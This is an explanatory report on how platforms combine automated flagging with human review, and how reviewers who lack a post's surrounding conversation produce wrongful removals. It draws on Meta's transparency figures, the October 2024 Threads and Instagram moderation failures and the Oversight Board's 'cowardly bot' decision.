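# How context loss in human review of automated content moderation produces wrongful enforcement

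## How automated flagging and human review work together

Content moderation means checking posts on an online platform against its rules and removing or restricting those that break them. Large platforms receive more posts than people could read, so software does most of the checking and passes some of the results to human reviewers. In the first half of 2025, Facebook removed 23.8 million pieces of ordinary user content in the European Union, 19.3 million of them automatically. Meta, Facebook's owner, published these figures in its *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025). The Digital Services Act is the EU law that requires large platforms to publish such figures.

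Reviewers often have to judge a flagged item whose meaning depends on context, which is information outside the item such as the conversation around it, the speaker's purpose or the account's history. Context loss occurs when a decision is made without context that existed and would have changed the outcome. It can produce wrongful enforcement, meaning a removal, restriction or suspension that the platform's own rules would not support if correctly applied to the full facts. The platform may still record such a decision as human-reviewed.

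Users also lose posts and accounts wrongly for reasons other than context loss. Software can misread an item whose meaning is plain. Reviewers can see the context but have to disregard it under a rule. Sometimes no person reviews the case. Users get much the same notice each time, but the problems need different fixes. For example, a better screen for reviewers doesn't help a user whose case no reviewer opened.

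### From upload to flag

Suppose a man admits in a comment thread that he ate his sister's birthday cake, and she replies, "I am going to kill you." The platform forbids threats of violence but allows obvious jokes.

On Facebook, her reply would be subject to rate limits, which cap how quickly an account can act, to stop bots. A matching system would also compare it with a matching bank, a store of fingerprints of items already judged. Each fingerprint, or hash, is a short string of characters that software computes from the item. The Markup, a newsroom that investigates technology companies, explains that "perceptual" hashing builds a partial fingerprint from features that survive editing, so an altered copy can still match. Facebook typically removes any identical or nearly identical copy it finds of a known violation.

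Automated systems can have trouble telling near copies apart. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) gives the example of a misleading health headline, a screenshot of that headline with a computer's menu bar across the top, and a third image in which two changed words make the headline true. A system that matches images loosely enough to catch the screenshot may also remove the true version.

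The sister's reply matches nothing in the bank, so whether it is flagged depends on the classifier, a trained model that scores how likely an item is to break a rule. At Meta, a separate enforcement system uses that score to decide whether to delete the item, demote it (show it to fewer people) or send it to a reviewer. The confidence threshold is the score above which the platform flags, queues or removes an item. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) analyses a design with two thresholds, in which software handles the highest and lowest scores and people review the ambiguous cases in between. If the platform removes everything above 0.95 and ignores everything below 0.50, a reply that scores 0.80 goes to a person.

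Companies choose these thresholds and can change them. At the start of the Israel–Gaza conflict in 2023, Meta temporarily lowered them for content from the region under its rules on hate speech, bullying, incitement and graphic violence. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, describes the result in *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* as a drastic removal of content that broke no rule. The same post could therefore stay up one week and be removed the next, even though neither its wording nor the rules had changed.

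A false positive is an item that the platform flags or acts on as a violation when it is not one. Many result from misreading the item itself. In an early Oversight Board case, a nudity classifier removed an Instagram picture about breast cancer symptoms, although the words "Breast Cancer" appeared at the top of the image in Portuguese and the rules allowed nudity for medical education. The picture alone contained enough information to make the right decision. Meta later improved how its software detects signals such as this text, and over 30 days in early 2023 the change helped send 2,500 more items to human review that the software would previously have removed.

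### The queue, the tool and the decision

The review queue is the ordered list of flagged items waiting for a human decision. Meta ranks items by severity, how fast people are sharing them, and how likely they are to violate a rule. User reports feed into the same process, but software resolves some of them without a human reading them.

Moderators' capacity determines how far down a ranked list of posts they get. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) models this for tweets. It calculates the share that moderators can review by dividing the number of reviews they can complete by the number of tweets, and it selects which tweets they review by ranking them on hatefulness score and engagement. In the paper's error analysis, an average of 38% across languages of the 0.5% of tweets with the highest hate scores were offensive but not hateful, meaning they contained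 profanity or aggression but did not target a protected group. A reviewer who starts at the top of such a list therefore sees many posts that look bad but are allowed.

The reviewer works in a review tool, software that displays the item and records the decision. According to Meta's *Training review teams*, the company's tool has a standard layout for each type of content, highlights slurs and the names of dangerous organisations, and explains certain words in pop-up notes. These features help a reviewer read the item itself, but it is harder to establish how much of the surrounding context the tool shows. Joshua Sklar, a former Facebook moderator, told The Markup that he could barely see anything besides the post. This narrow view also lets violations through. Sklar gave the example of a series of images that together spelled out a racial slur, which a moderator looking at one image would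 miss. Robert Gorwa, who researches platform governance, had heard similar accounts and said that the full thread is usually not available.

Meta declined to tell The Markup what Instagram's moderators can see. Meta's *How review teams work* acknowledges that bullying requires extra context because it often reflects personal relationships. It promises reviewers additional information "when necessary" but doesn't say who decides when that is. Practice varies between companies. New America's *The Limitations of Automated Tools in Content Moderation*, an older survey by a US think tank, notes that moderators on some platforms can look up information about the accused user.

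The reviewer sees six words and a highlighted verb, removes the reply, and labels it with the rule it supposedly broke. Meta uses such labels to train its classifiers and maintain its matching banks, so her decision has effects beyond this thread.

### The strike and the appeal

After a removal the platform may record a strike, a violation that counts towards penalties on the account. Meta's *Restricting accounts* lays out the usual ladder for Facebook:

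| Strikes | Usual consequence |
|---|---|
| 1 | Warning |
| 2 to 6 | Temporary loss of some features, such as posting in groups |
| 7 | One day without creating content |
| 8 | Three days |
| 9 | Seven days |
| 10 or more | 30 days |

If an account keeps violating the rules after repeated warnings, the platform permanently closes it, which is called account disablement. Strikes expire after a year, but according to Meta's *Counting strikes*, one sufficiently severe violation, such as posting child sexual exploitation content, can close an account at once. The Oversight Board also worries that automated removals can accumulate and disable an account faster than a person would normally intervene.

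The sister can appeal. If Meta agrees that her reply followed the rules, it restores the reply and cancels the strike. The overturn rate is the share of appealed decisions that the platform reverses. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) puts this rate at 30% of 165 million appealed decisions across platforms in the EU. The percentages below, calculated from Meta's counts for Facebook, allow a comparison between rules. They are approximate because some restored items were appealed in earlier periods.

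| Rule (Facebook, EU, January to June 2025) | Removals | Automated share | Restored, as share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10,943,611 | 99% | 27% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2,884,181 | 94% | 55% |
| Hateful conduct | 923,388 | 49% | 12% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1,355,744 | 15% | 17% |
| Violence and incitement | 682,851 | 11% | 16% |
| All rules | 23,800,120 | 81% | 35% |

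Automation plays the smallest role in enforcing the rules on bullying and violence, where a relationship or tone of voice can determine whether a comment breaks the rule. Appeals under those rules also succeed less often than average. Two explanations fit these counts. People may make fewer mistakes than software, or the second reviewer may see the same comment without context and so tend to reach the same decision as the first.

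Meta also publishes an "automation overturn rate" of 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram together. This is far lower than 35% mainly because it is a share of all automated actions, whether or not anyone appealed. Meta cautions that some restored items were not errors and that some errors are never reversed.

### Review before enforcement, or only on appeal

A person reviewed the sister's reply before anything happened to it. In the other common arrangement, software removes the item first, and a person reviews it only if the user objects. According to Social Media Today, TikTok reported that automated systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without human review in the second half of 2025, and that 97.6% of automated decisions were confirmed as correct.

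When human reviewers handle only appeals, they see only the removals that users contest. In one six-month period in the EU, Facebook removed 23.8 million items and received about 2.25 million complaints about removed content, or fewer than one for every ten removals. Most of the uncontested items were spam or other material that nobody would defend, but some users do not notice a removal or do not think an appeal is worth the trouble.

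An appeal does not guarantee human review. In the Al-Shifa Hospital case, which concerned footage of a strike during Israeli operations in Gaza, Meta's systems removed the video and then rejected the user's appeal, both times based on a classifier score. No human reviewer considered the video's context at either stage.

Content moderation is relying more on software. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would deploy more advanced AI systems for enforcement over the next few years and rely less on outside vendors. People would still play a key role in the riskiest decisions, including appeals over disabled accounts. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture among the companies that have supplied human moderators.

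Outsiders have few ways to check where people are involved in moderation. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026), a study of a smaller social network, treats labels that arrive at scale within seconds as probably automatic and labels that take hours or days as a sign of substantial human involvement. Even when this inference is correct, it doesn't show what the reviewer saw.

### Where context gets lost

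Context can drop out at several points between the upload and the last appeal. The examples are invented except where they name an event.

- The platform never captures it. The siblings joked about the cake over dinner, and no record of that exists online.
- The review tool does not show it. The confession sits two comments above the reply, but the reviewer sees only the reply; a faulty tool had this effect on Threads and Instagram in October 2024.
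- The rule excludes it. The reviewer can read the whole exchange, but her instructions tell her to judge the threatening phrase alone.
- The reviewer does not know it. "I will kill you" is a stock tease in the siblings' dialect, and she has never lived where people speak it.
- The reviewer has no time for it. The thread is one click away and there are hundreds of items left in the queue.
- It is missing again on appeal. The form has no space for an explanation, and the second reviewer gets the same six words.

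Meta's staffing figures by language cannot show how much harm thin staffing does. Across Facebook and Instagram, Meta listed one reviewer for Maltese, three each for Estonian and Latvian, and none for Irish. About 4,600 others worldwide review material, such as nudity, that Meta considers independent of language. On Facebook, Maltese had the highest automation overturn rate of any official EU language, at 24.7%, but Italian, with 343 reviewers, came close at 23.1%, and Irish had only 6.3%. A low rate may mean that the software made few mistakes in that language, or that few people asked for a reversal or got one.

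*Power Echoes* (2026), a study of bias in moderating conflicts between unequal parties, cites earlier research in which heavy workloads impaired moderators' attention and judgment.

Users could most easily supply missing context when they appeal, but New America found that some platforms gave them no way to do so. Following a recommendation from the Oversight Board, Meta now lets people who appeal a hate-speech removal state their purpose. In February 2024 it received more than seven million such appeals, and eight in ten users used this option. Of those, one in three said that the post was a joke, and one in five said that it was meant to raise awareness. Some will have been untruthful, but no such statement was available when the posts were first removed.

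### An invented example in numbers

A small reviewer error rate can matter a great deal when most posts are innocent. All the numbers in this example are invented.

If 1% of 1,000,000 posts break a rule, there are 10,000 violations and 990,000 innocent posts. A classifier that catches 80% of the violations and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent posts produces 8,000 correct flags and 9,900 false ones. If all 17,900 flagged posts go to human review, more than half of the posts reviewers see are innocent, even though the classifier flags only 1% of innocent posts.

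Reviewers remove 95% of the true violations in the queue, or 7,600 posts. What happens to the innocent ones depends on how often reviewers wrongly confirm a false flag:

| False flags wrongly confirmed | Innocent posts removed | Total removals | Innocent share of removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 495 | 8,095 | about 6% |
| 30% | 2,970 | 10,570 | about 28% |

Both rows use the same classifier. Review helps even in the second row, because automatically removing everything in the queue would have taken down all 9,900 innocent posts, 55% of the total. But if the rise from 5% to 30% comes from hiding the conversation, then hiding it leads human reviewers to remove 2,475 more innocent posts.

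Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* estimates that about one in ten removals on Facebook and Instagram was an error. Reviewers in the example would reach that error rate if they wrongly confirmed about 8.5% of false flags. The comparison is rough because most of Meta's removals never pass through a review queue. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts the company's mistakes at less than 0.1% of all content produced, which sounds much milder but is compatible with the earlier figure. In the invented example, the 495 wrongful removals are 6% of removals and 0.05% of posts.

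When violations are rarer, a larger share of removals are wrongful. Meta put the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook at 0.15% to 0.16% in late 2025. Prevalence measures views, not posts, but as a rough guide, suppose that 0.15% of the million posts broke the rule, with everything else unchanged. Correct removals would fall to 1,140, false flags would hardly change, and innocent posts would make up about 30% of removals at the lower reviewer error rate and about 72% at the higher one.

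### Why the reviewer is not an independent check

It is tempting to treat the two stages as separate safeguards and multiply their error rates. The chance that an innocent post comes down is

P(removed | innocent) = P(flagged | innocent) × P(confirmed | flagged and innocent).

With the invented numbers this is 0.01 × 0.05, or one innocent post in 2,000. The formula is correct, but the second factor is easy to underestimate. Suppose a platform tests its reviewers on randomly chosen innocent posts and finds that they wrongly remove 0.5% of them. If their errors were independent of the classifier's, they would remove only about 50 of the 9,900 false flags. But false flags are not a random sample of innocent posts, because the classifier selected them for their resemblance to violations. A reviewer who sees only what the classifier processed can judge only by that resemblance. "I am going to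 kill you" reads like a threat to both because neither saw the confession about the cake, which could have shown that it was a joke.

The flag also influences the person who checks it. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. They corrected wrong suggestions less often when a correction took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. Annotating data differs from moderating a platform, and experiments on raters who judge posts with and without context are more directly relevant. But the effort condition resembles a review queue, where confirming a flag may take one click and looking up the thread takes several.

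Errors by reviewers and classifiers can also reinforce each other. When the reviewer labels the sister's joke as a threat, the label can enter the training data, and the next version of the classifier may rate similar jokes as more likely to be threats. Meta audits random samples of decisions by both its algorithms and its reviewers, but an auditor who sees as little context as the reviewer did would probably mark the removal as correct.

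Sometimes the reviewer has less information than the software. Meta gives the example of an account takeover in which somebody logs in from a new location, changes the password and edits the profile. Each step looks harmless in isolation to a person reviewing the account, but Meta says that in early tests an AI system recognised the combination as a threat. A reviewer who sees only one of those steps cannot tell whether the system was right, and has to accept or overrule the flag without knowing.

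## Threads and Instagram, October 2024: a review tool that hid the conversation

In October 2024, users of Instagram and Threads, Meta's text-based social network, complained that Meta was removing harmless posts and closing accounts for no good reason. Adam Mosseri, who runs both services, replied that reviewers had been judging posts without seeing the conversations around them. His explanation fits some complaints well and others badly, and Meta has published too little to show how many there are of each.

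### The complaints and Mosseri's two statements

On Wednesday 9 October Umar Shakir, a writer at the technology site The Verge, said Meta had deleted his account because it thought he was underage. Meta also locked the account of a colleague who had joked about dying in a heatwave. Her words were "I want to die", according to ProPakistani's *Instagram and Threads Are Banning Users Left and Right for No Reason* (2024). Nieman Lab (2024), which covers the news industry, cited The Verge's reporting that some users said they had lost accounts or features for linking to articles on controversial topics. "Threads Moderation Failures" trended that week.

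Threads also blocked and sometimes suspended users for mentioning "cracker" or "cracker jacks", according to Techdirt, a US blog on technology policy. "Cracker" can be a slur for white people, but both terms also refer to snacks.

Mosseri first told individual users that he was looking into their complaints, then gave a fuller explanation on Friday 11 October. Tech.co's *Head of Instagram Admits Failures In Threads Moderation* quotes him as writing that reviewers "were making calls without being provided the context on how conversations played out". He specified that these reviewers were people, and said they lacked context because a tool Meta had built broke. He also said that Meta had already found mistakes and made changes. The Verge's *Adam Mosseri acknowledges 'mistakes' in Threads' broken moderation* (2024) took him to mean that people still decided what to remove and whom to ban, while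 the algorithm only flagged posts for them.

The first statement would be true even if the tool had never displayed conversations. The second implies that the tool normally showed more and that a repair would restore the missing material. Outsiders cannot check this because they don't know what the tool showed when it worked. Seven months earlier, Meta had declined to comment to The Markup on what Instagram's reviewers can see (*How Automated Content Moderation Works Even When It Doesn't Work*, 2024).

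Meta's reviewers could learn from the pop-up notes that explain certain words that "cracker" is sometimes an insult, but not that a thread was about cheese. If reviewers on Threads normally see as little of the conversation as Joshua Sklar did when he moderated Facebook posts, they may still have had a narrow view of it after the tool was repaired.

### A reconstruction: how a harmless reply becomes a violation

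The following sequence is a reconstruction with invented posts. Meta has not described the fault in this much detail.

Someone posts a photo of a cheese board and asks which item to throw away. A friend replies, "The dry old cracker on the left."

1. The classifier gives the reply a fairly high score for hate speech, because "cracker" appears next to two unflattering adjectives.
2. The score is too low for automatic removal and too high to ignore, so the reply enters the review queue.
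3. The review tool should load the parent post, meaning the post that the friend was answering. It fails to do so and displays the reply alone.
4. The reviewer sees seven words that read like an insult to an elderly white man with left-wing politics. She removes the reply as hate speech.
5. The platform records a strike and tells the friend that he broke the rule on hate speech.
6. He appeals. A second reviewer opens the same tool, sees the same seven words and confirms the removal.

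The classifier's flag was a false positive, which the reviewer was there to catch. She would have needed about two seconds to do so if her screen had shown the photograph. Because it didn't, removing the reply was a reasonable decision given the evidence she had.

How long the failure at step 3 could go unnoticed depends on what the tool showed the reviewer. If it displayed an empty box where the parent post belonged, she would know that something was missing and could skip the item or report the fault. If it displayed the reply alone, like an ordinary standalone post, she would have no reason to suspect a problem, and the failure could continue for much longer. Mosseri did not say in his statements which of these happened.

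A fault like this would cause extra mistakes on replies, especially jokes, sarcasm and short answers to questions, but would not change how reviewers treated posts that make sense alone. Meta could test Mosseri's explanation by checking whether the wrongful removals from those weeks were mostly replies, but it has not published such a check.

### Which complaints the explanation fits

Hidden conversations could easily explain a penalty for the single word "cracker" if the word was a reply to someone else's post. A penalty for "cracker jacks" is harder to explain this way because the phrase names a snack even without context. Techdirt argues that most people looking at these posts would have recognised that nobody meant a slur. Software that flags "cracker" wherever it appears would make this mistake whether or not the thread was visible.

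The heatwave joke may or may not be an example of lost context. If the writer mentioned the heat in an earlier post and then replied "I want to die", a reviewer who saw only the reply might reasonably have worried about her. If she mentioned the heat in the same sentence, the reviewer had all the context needed.

Missing context explains the closed accounts of supposed under-13s least well, though it could have started some of these cases. Suppose someone asks, "What's your mental age?" and a woman of 40 replies, "I'm eleven." With the question hidden, she appears to be admitting that she is a child. But Andrew Tarantola reports in *TikTok lays off hundreds for AI moderators while Instagram blames humans* that the accounts stayed locked even after users uploaded proof of age. A passport would establish the woman's age without the hidden question, so if her account stays closed after she sends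 one, something else must be keeping it closed. Perhaps nobody has opened the document, or software has rejected it.

Tarantola reports that Meta's press office told TechCrunch that not all of the problems were connected to human moderators, and that the company was still investigating the age checks. Users had also complained that Meta was marking their posts as spam and showing them to fewer people. Human error is unlikely to be the main cause of the spam labels if Threads and Instagram work like Facebook, where software carries out almost all spam removals in the EU.

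Two more suspensions on Threads, which Techdirt places after the "cracker" cases, raise further doubts. Threads suspended Amanda Katz, an opinions editor at the Washington Post, after she asked whether people knew what Hitler did. According to Techdirt, she was responding to praise of Hitler by Donald Trump. Drew Harwell, a reporter at the same newspaper, then posted about her suspension and quoted her as standing by her views of Hitler: "Not a good guy." Threads suspended him too, almost immediately by his account. It later restored the accounts.

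A reviewer who read Harwell's post to the end would have seen that it wasn't praise, even without the thread. This counts against missing context as the cause of his suspension, because a repaired tool would not have helped anyone who misread the post. It leaves open whether the tool caused the earlier removals. The speed of the suspension also suggests that software acted alone, although a fast human decision is possible. Techdirt suspected an automatic rule against mentioning Hitler, and found it hard to believe that a company of Meta's size lacked tools for showing context. The company's size is weaker evidence against Mosseri's claim that a tool broke, since large companies' tools do break.

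### What Meta left out

Meta has not published how many decisions its reviewers made with the broken tool. The known cases come largely from journalists, who notice a wrongful suspension and can write about it. These could be most of the cases or a small sample of a very large number.

The company also hasn't published how long the fault lasted. With the dates, a user could work out whether a reviewer used the broken tool to judge her post, and perhaps her appeal.

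Meta has also not announced whether it reopened earlier decisions. Mosseri promised that reviewers would make better decisions in the future, once they had the context. Fixing the tool does not restore posts that were already removed or cancel the strikes that followed. Meta's strikes usually expire after a year, so an uncorrected strike from October 2024 could have counted against the account's owner until October 2025.

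Some users got their accounts back. Meta reinstated Shakir's on Thursday 10 October, the day after he described his case in The Verge. It gave him no explanation and did not answer The Verge's questions about why it was deleting posts and accounts. He had found the appeal process exhausting. It is unknown whether users without a readership fared as well.

### Meta's error figures from 2025 on

Meta soon conceded that its mistakes went well beyond one tool. Northeastern University's *Meta says it's moderating too harshly with more scrutiny coming* reports that after the US election of November 2024, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote that the company's error rates were "too high" and that it penalised too many people unfairly. In January 2025 Meta announced changes meant to allow more speech and reduce mistakes. Its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) states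 that Meta was removing millions of items a day in December 2024, and estimates that one or two in every ten of those removals may have been wrong.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) claimed further progress in the United States. Meta's third-quarter report gave worldwide figures, and its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) has the latest ones.

| Period | Published figure | Coverage |
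|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 10% to 20% of removals possibly wrong | Leaves out action against large-scale adversarial spam |
| End of 2024 to March 2025 | Mistakes down by half | United States |
| January to mid-2025 | Mistakes down by more than 75%, measured weekly | United States |
| July to September 2025 | Over 90% of removals correct on Facebook, over 87% on Instagram | Worldwide |
| End of June 2026 | About 91% correct on Facebook, about 92% on Instagram | Worldwide |

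Between the last two rows, Meta reported that a bug had briefly more than doubled the number of wrongful removals in the final quarter of 2025. It did not identify the bug.

The rows do not form a single trend. The American figures are counts of mistakes, which fall when a platform removes less, even if the share of wrong removals stays the same. Meta removed less under many of its rules in early 2025. It had switched off some error-prone automated systems, raised confidence thresholds, used additional signals in some classifiers, and in some cases required several layers of review before a removal. These changes can prevent many false positives, but none of them shows reviewers more of the conversation. If every reviewer had used the same broken tool, an extra layer of review would not have saved the cheese-board reply.

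The worldwide percentages measure precision, which Meta's *Precision* (2025) defines as the share of items Meta acted on that broke a rule. Meta estimates it by sampling those items and having people label each one as violating or not. Two people may label the same item, with a third to break a tie.

This method works only if the labellers know enough to recognise a mistake. Meta does not say there whether they see the conversation. If they see the cracker reply alone, two of them may agree that it is hate speech, in which case the tie-breaker is not needed and the wrongful removal will count as correct. A tool that hid context from labellers as well as reviewers could therefore cause thousands of mistakes without lowering the published precision.

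The overall percentage can also hide a poor record under a particular rule. Meta acts on hundreds of millions of items of spam on Facebook each quarter, but fewer than ten million under its rule on violence and incitement. For this reason, Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) calculates mistakes separately for each type of violation before adding them up:

wrongful removals = sum over all rules of (removals under the rule × (1 − precision for the rule)).

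In a hypothetical example, a platform removes 200 million items as spam with 92% precision and eight million as threats with 70% precision. Overall precision is 91%, almost the same as for spam alone, yet 2.4 million of the items removed as threats were not threats. Facebook's actual figure of about 91% could hide a similar gap, because the jokes and quarrels that depend most on context make up a small part of the total.

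Hannah Nightingale reports in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, an article for the conservative news site The Post Millennial, that there were more than 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and more than 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025. If she reports Meta's numbers correctly, the two platforms together made about 570,000 wrongful removals a day.

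Meta defines both measures for content on Facebook and Instagram and does not mention Threads. Neither measure counts closed accounts. If the failures of October 2024 happened again, these statistics could include a comment wrongly removed from Instagram, but they would not include a reply removed from Threads or an adult's account that Meta closed because it mistook the owner for a child.

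## The "cowardly bot" comment, 2021: a rule applied to one phrase

Showing reviewers the conversation helps only if they are allowed to consider it. In early 2021 Facebook removed a Russian user's comment because it called another user a "cowardly bot". The rule on bullying applied regardless of the argument that led to the insult.

The Oversight Board reversed the removal on 26 May 2021, the Indian newspaper OrissaPOST reported in *Oversight Board overturns another FB decision to remove comment* (2021). The Board is a group of 21 experts from outside Meta, which was still called Facebook at the time. Users can appeal to it after Meta has decided against them. A panel of five members prepares each decision, and a majority of the Board approves it. Meta must obey the ruling on the individual post but only has to respond to the Board's wider recommendations. The Board judges removals by Meta's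 rules and stated values and by international human rights standards, so it can overturn a removal that followed the rules.

### The exchange

On 23 January, people across Russia protested in support of the imprisoned opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The next day, a user posted pictures, a video and text about the protests. The Oversight Board's *Pro-Navalny protests in Russia* refers to the two people in the dispute that followed as the Protest Critic and the Protester. The Critic wrote that the protesters in Moscow were all schoolchildren, mentally "slow" and "shamelessly used". The Critic dismissed other users' objections, called Navalny a "pocket clown" and "rotten", and called people who had brought their grandparents to the protests "morons".

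The Protester, who claimed to be elderly and to have joined the protest in Saint Petersburg, then replied that many elderly and disabled people had been there. The reply said the Critic was deeply mistaken to think that anyone had manipulated the young protesters, and it ended with the words "cowardly bot". The Protester later explained that the Critic had seemed like a paid commenter with no first-hand experience of the protests.

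The Critic reported the comment for bullying and harassment. According to Meta's *Case on a comment related to the January 2021 protests in Russia*, human moderators reviewed it because of that report, so the case did not begin with a classifier's mistake. Meta removed the whole comment. The Protester appealed, and within four minutes Meta had reviewed the comment again and upheld the removal. Meta told the Board that this was a normal time for an appeal.

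### What the reviewers had to decide

The rule prohibited "negative character or ability claims" about private adults if the person concerned reported them. Meta's confidential guidance, which the Oversight Board quotes, defined a negative character claim as a term or description that attacks someone's mental or moral qualities, such as temperament or personality. Claims solely about a person's actions did not count. In practice a reviewer had four questions to answer:

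1. Is the target a private adult?
2. Does the comment refer to that person by name?
3. Does it make a negative character claim?
4. Did that person report it?

Meta answered yes to all four. It counted "cowardly", but not "bot", as a negative character claim. The difference between criticizing character and criticizing conduct is small. "You are a coward" attacks a person's character, but "it was cowardly to write that" might pass as criticism of an action.

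The rule let reviewers consider two facts from outside the comment, the target's status and who had reported it, but not what the Critic had written first. The rule probably did not cover the Critic's own insults, which were directed at a public figure and at protesters in general, so the Protester could not have used it to have them removed.

### Hidden by the tool or excluded by the rule

The Board's decision does not describe what the reviewers saw, which may have been the whole thread or only the comment. Meta acknowledged in its reply to the Board that some signs of context are "not necessarily available at every stage" of review. But the rule would have produced the same result even if the reviewers had seen the whole thread. Meta told the Board that it weighs free speech against safety when it writes its rules, and that moderators then decide solely on the reported item.

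The full comment also made clear that it was about a protest, that the writer claimed to have been there, and that the writer was disputing someone's account of it. None of this context could prevent the comment's removal under the rule.

The "cowardly bot" problem needs a different fix from the problem in the invented cheese-board example, where the reviewer removed the reply because her tool hid the photograph.

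| Change | Cheese-board reply | "Cowardly bot" comment |
|---|---|---|
| Show the reviewer the conversation | Stays up, because the cracker is food | Still comes down, because "cowardly" is still a character claim |
| Let the reviewer weigh context, but don't show the conversation | Still comes down, because the photograph is missing | Uncertain: the comment reveals a political argument but not the Critic's insults |
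| Do both | Stays up | Could stay up |

Seeing the thread would not have changed the decision under the rule, so the removal of the "cowardly bot" comment was not a case of context loss. It was also not clearly wrongful enforcement, because the Board accepted that the removal followed the rule. If Meta had included the comment in the samples it uses to measure precision, its labellers should have marked the removal as correct, however much of the thread they could see.

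In the introduction to its bullying rule, Meta said it removes content "meant to degrade or shame" private individuals. If reviewers also had to apply that test, the Protester could have argued that the comment was meant to correct a false claim. The Oversight Board found it unclear whether the introduction limited the prohibitions that followed or only explained them.

In January 2021, Meta had classed the possible protests as a high-risk event and asked moderators to flag content when they were unsure whether it broke the rules. The Board thought Meta's knowledge of the political situation should have led to a more careful assessment. But a reviewer working through the four questions had little reason to be unsure about this comment.

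When a post has several images, Meta sometimes sends a reviewer only one of them. The Board has asked Meta to make sure reviewers can see the rest before they decide. Meta replied in November 2025 that it was assessing whether this was feasible, and its *Oversight Board recommendations* gave the same answer in June 2026.

### Meta's case for a simple rule

Meta defended the removal partly as protection for the person insulted. It argued that leaving up attacks on people's character can also silence them, by making them feel unsafe and less likely to join a discussion. It required the target to make the report because this helps show whether the person feels bullied. Meta also argued that milder measures than removal would have left the Critic exposed to harassment.

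Meta's defence also concerned scale. It wrote that guidance tied to particular political or social situations could make enforcement too subjective. If each reviewer had to decide whether a quarrel was political and whether both sides were equally rude, one might leave "cowardly" up and another might remove it from the same thread. Meta also wrote that ordinary moderators are less able than its specialist teams to assess intent, and that giving moderators more information might slow them down without making them more accurate.

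Whether that last claim is right depends on what counts as accurate. If accuracy means answering the four questions correctly, the thread adds little, because it does not change whether "cowardly" is a character claim or who reported it. But if accuracy means telling bullying from a heated argument, the thread may be the best evidence available. Meta's reply included no measurements of accuracy or speed under either arrangement.

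Meta's concern for the target is harder to answer. Suppose a woman comments on plans for a new road, and strangers spend a week calling her a coward. The road is a public issue, so a reviewer who gives political debate too much protection might leave every insult up. The Board acknowledged that women and vulnerable groups face a higher risk of online bullying. It asked Meta to assess the political and social context, not to exempt political insults in general. A reviewer could then take the repeated attacks on the woman into account, but reviewers would still disagree about which insults to remove.

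### The Board's answer

The Oversight Board accepted that the Critic was a private individual and that "cowardly" could be a negative character claim. It then applied a three-part test from human rights law, which requires a restriction on speech to be clear, to serve a legitimate aim, and to be necessary and proportionate to that aim.

The Board found that the rule had a legitimate aim but was unclear, because it did not define its key terms or distinguish bullying from harassment. It also found the removal disproportionate. The Critic had chosen to join a public debate and had used language at least as harsh as the Protester's. The comment was not part of a repeated attack, and nothing suggested that the Protester had power over the Critic, who could have blocked or muted the Protester. The Board gave extra weight to political speech because Russia routinely suppresses it.

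The Board had less evidence about harm. It inferred from the tone of the thread that any harm to the Critic was probably minor, but it did not invite the Critic to make a statement and acknowledged that it did not know the actual effect. Under its rule, Meta would have removed the comment whether the Critic reported it out of distress or, as the Protester alleged, to keep people from seeing contrary opinions.

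Much of the disagreement was about when to weigh speech against safety. Meta did this once, when it wrote the rule, and accepted some bad results in exchange for consistency. The Board wanted reviewers to weigh them again when a removal could stifle political debate. In June 2021 Meta offered to study a compromise that would let moderators pass such cases on for additional review. It later closed the recommendation without further action.

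### Six recommendations and their results

Meta restored the comment, as it was required to. The Board's six recommendations were not binding. Their outcomes below come from Meta's June 2021 replies and its June 2026 status list. "Complete" means that Meta has finished whatever it agreed to do.

| Recommendation | Answer in June 2021 | Status in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Explain how the rule's introduction relates to its prohibitions | Implementing in part | In part, complete |
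| Distinguish bullying from harassment | Assessing feasibility | No further action |
| Define the categories of target and arrange the rule by them | Implementing fully | In part, complete |
| Give examples of allowed and prohibited content | Implementing in part | In part, complete |
| Require an assessment of political and social context | Assessing feasibility | No further action |
| Notify users when a single word or phrase caused a removal | Assessing feasibility | In part, complete |

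The recommendation on context would have changed how reviewers judged the "cowardly bot" comment. Meta rejected that recommendation but adopted a version of the one on notices.

### A notice before posting

The Board had asked Meta to tell users after a removal if one word or phrase was the cause, so that they could repost the rest. Meta's notice appears before any removal, when software detects with high confidence that a post may break a rule. The user can then delete the post and publish an edited version. In June 2021 Meta described such a notice as already active in English and under test in other languages, so the Board's recommendation cannot account for the whole feature. At that time the notice did not identify the offending words.

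A Russian version of the warning might have helped the Protester, who could have deleted "cowardly" and kept the argument about the protests. But if a user ignores the warning and the comment later reaches a reviewer, the warning gives the reviewer no new information, unlike the explanations that users can add to some appeals.

Meta's *Notifying Users Before Posting Potential Violations* reports that over 12 weeks in 2023 the notice appeared on more than 100 million pieces of content, including more than 17 million for bullying and harassment. Users deleted their posts after more than 20% of all notices and more than 25% of bullying notices. That makes at least 20 million deleted posts, over four million of them after bullying notices.

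These figures do not show how many wrongful removals the notice prevented. To estimate that, Meta would have to publish how many of the deleted posts it would otherwise have removed, and how many of those removals would have been mistakes. It would also help to know how many users posted an edited version and how many gave up.

The notice could suppress permitted speech without adding to the count of wrongful removals. If 10% of the 17 million bullying notices were false positives and users deleted a quarter of those posts, 425,000 permitted posts would disappear, with no removal for anyone to appeal. False positives are hard to avoid under the bullying rule because some insults break it only if the target reports them, and nobody can report a comment before it appears.

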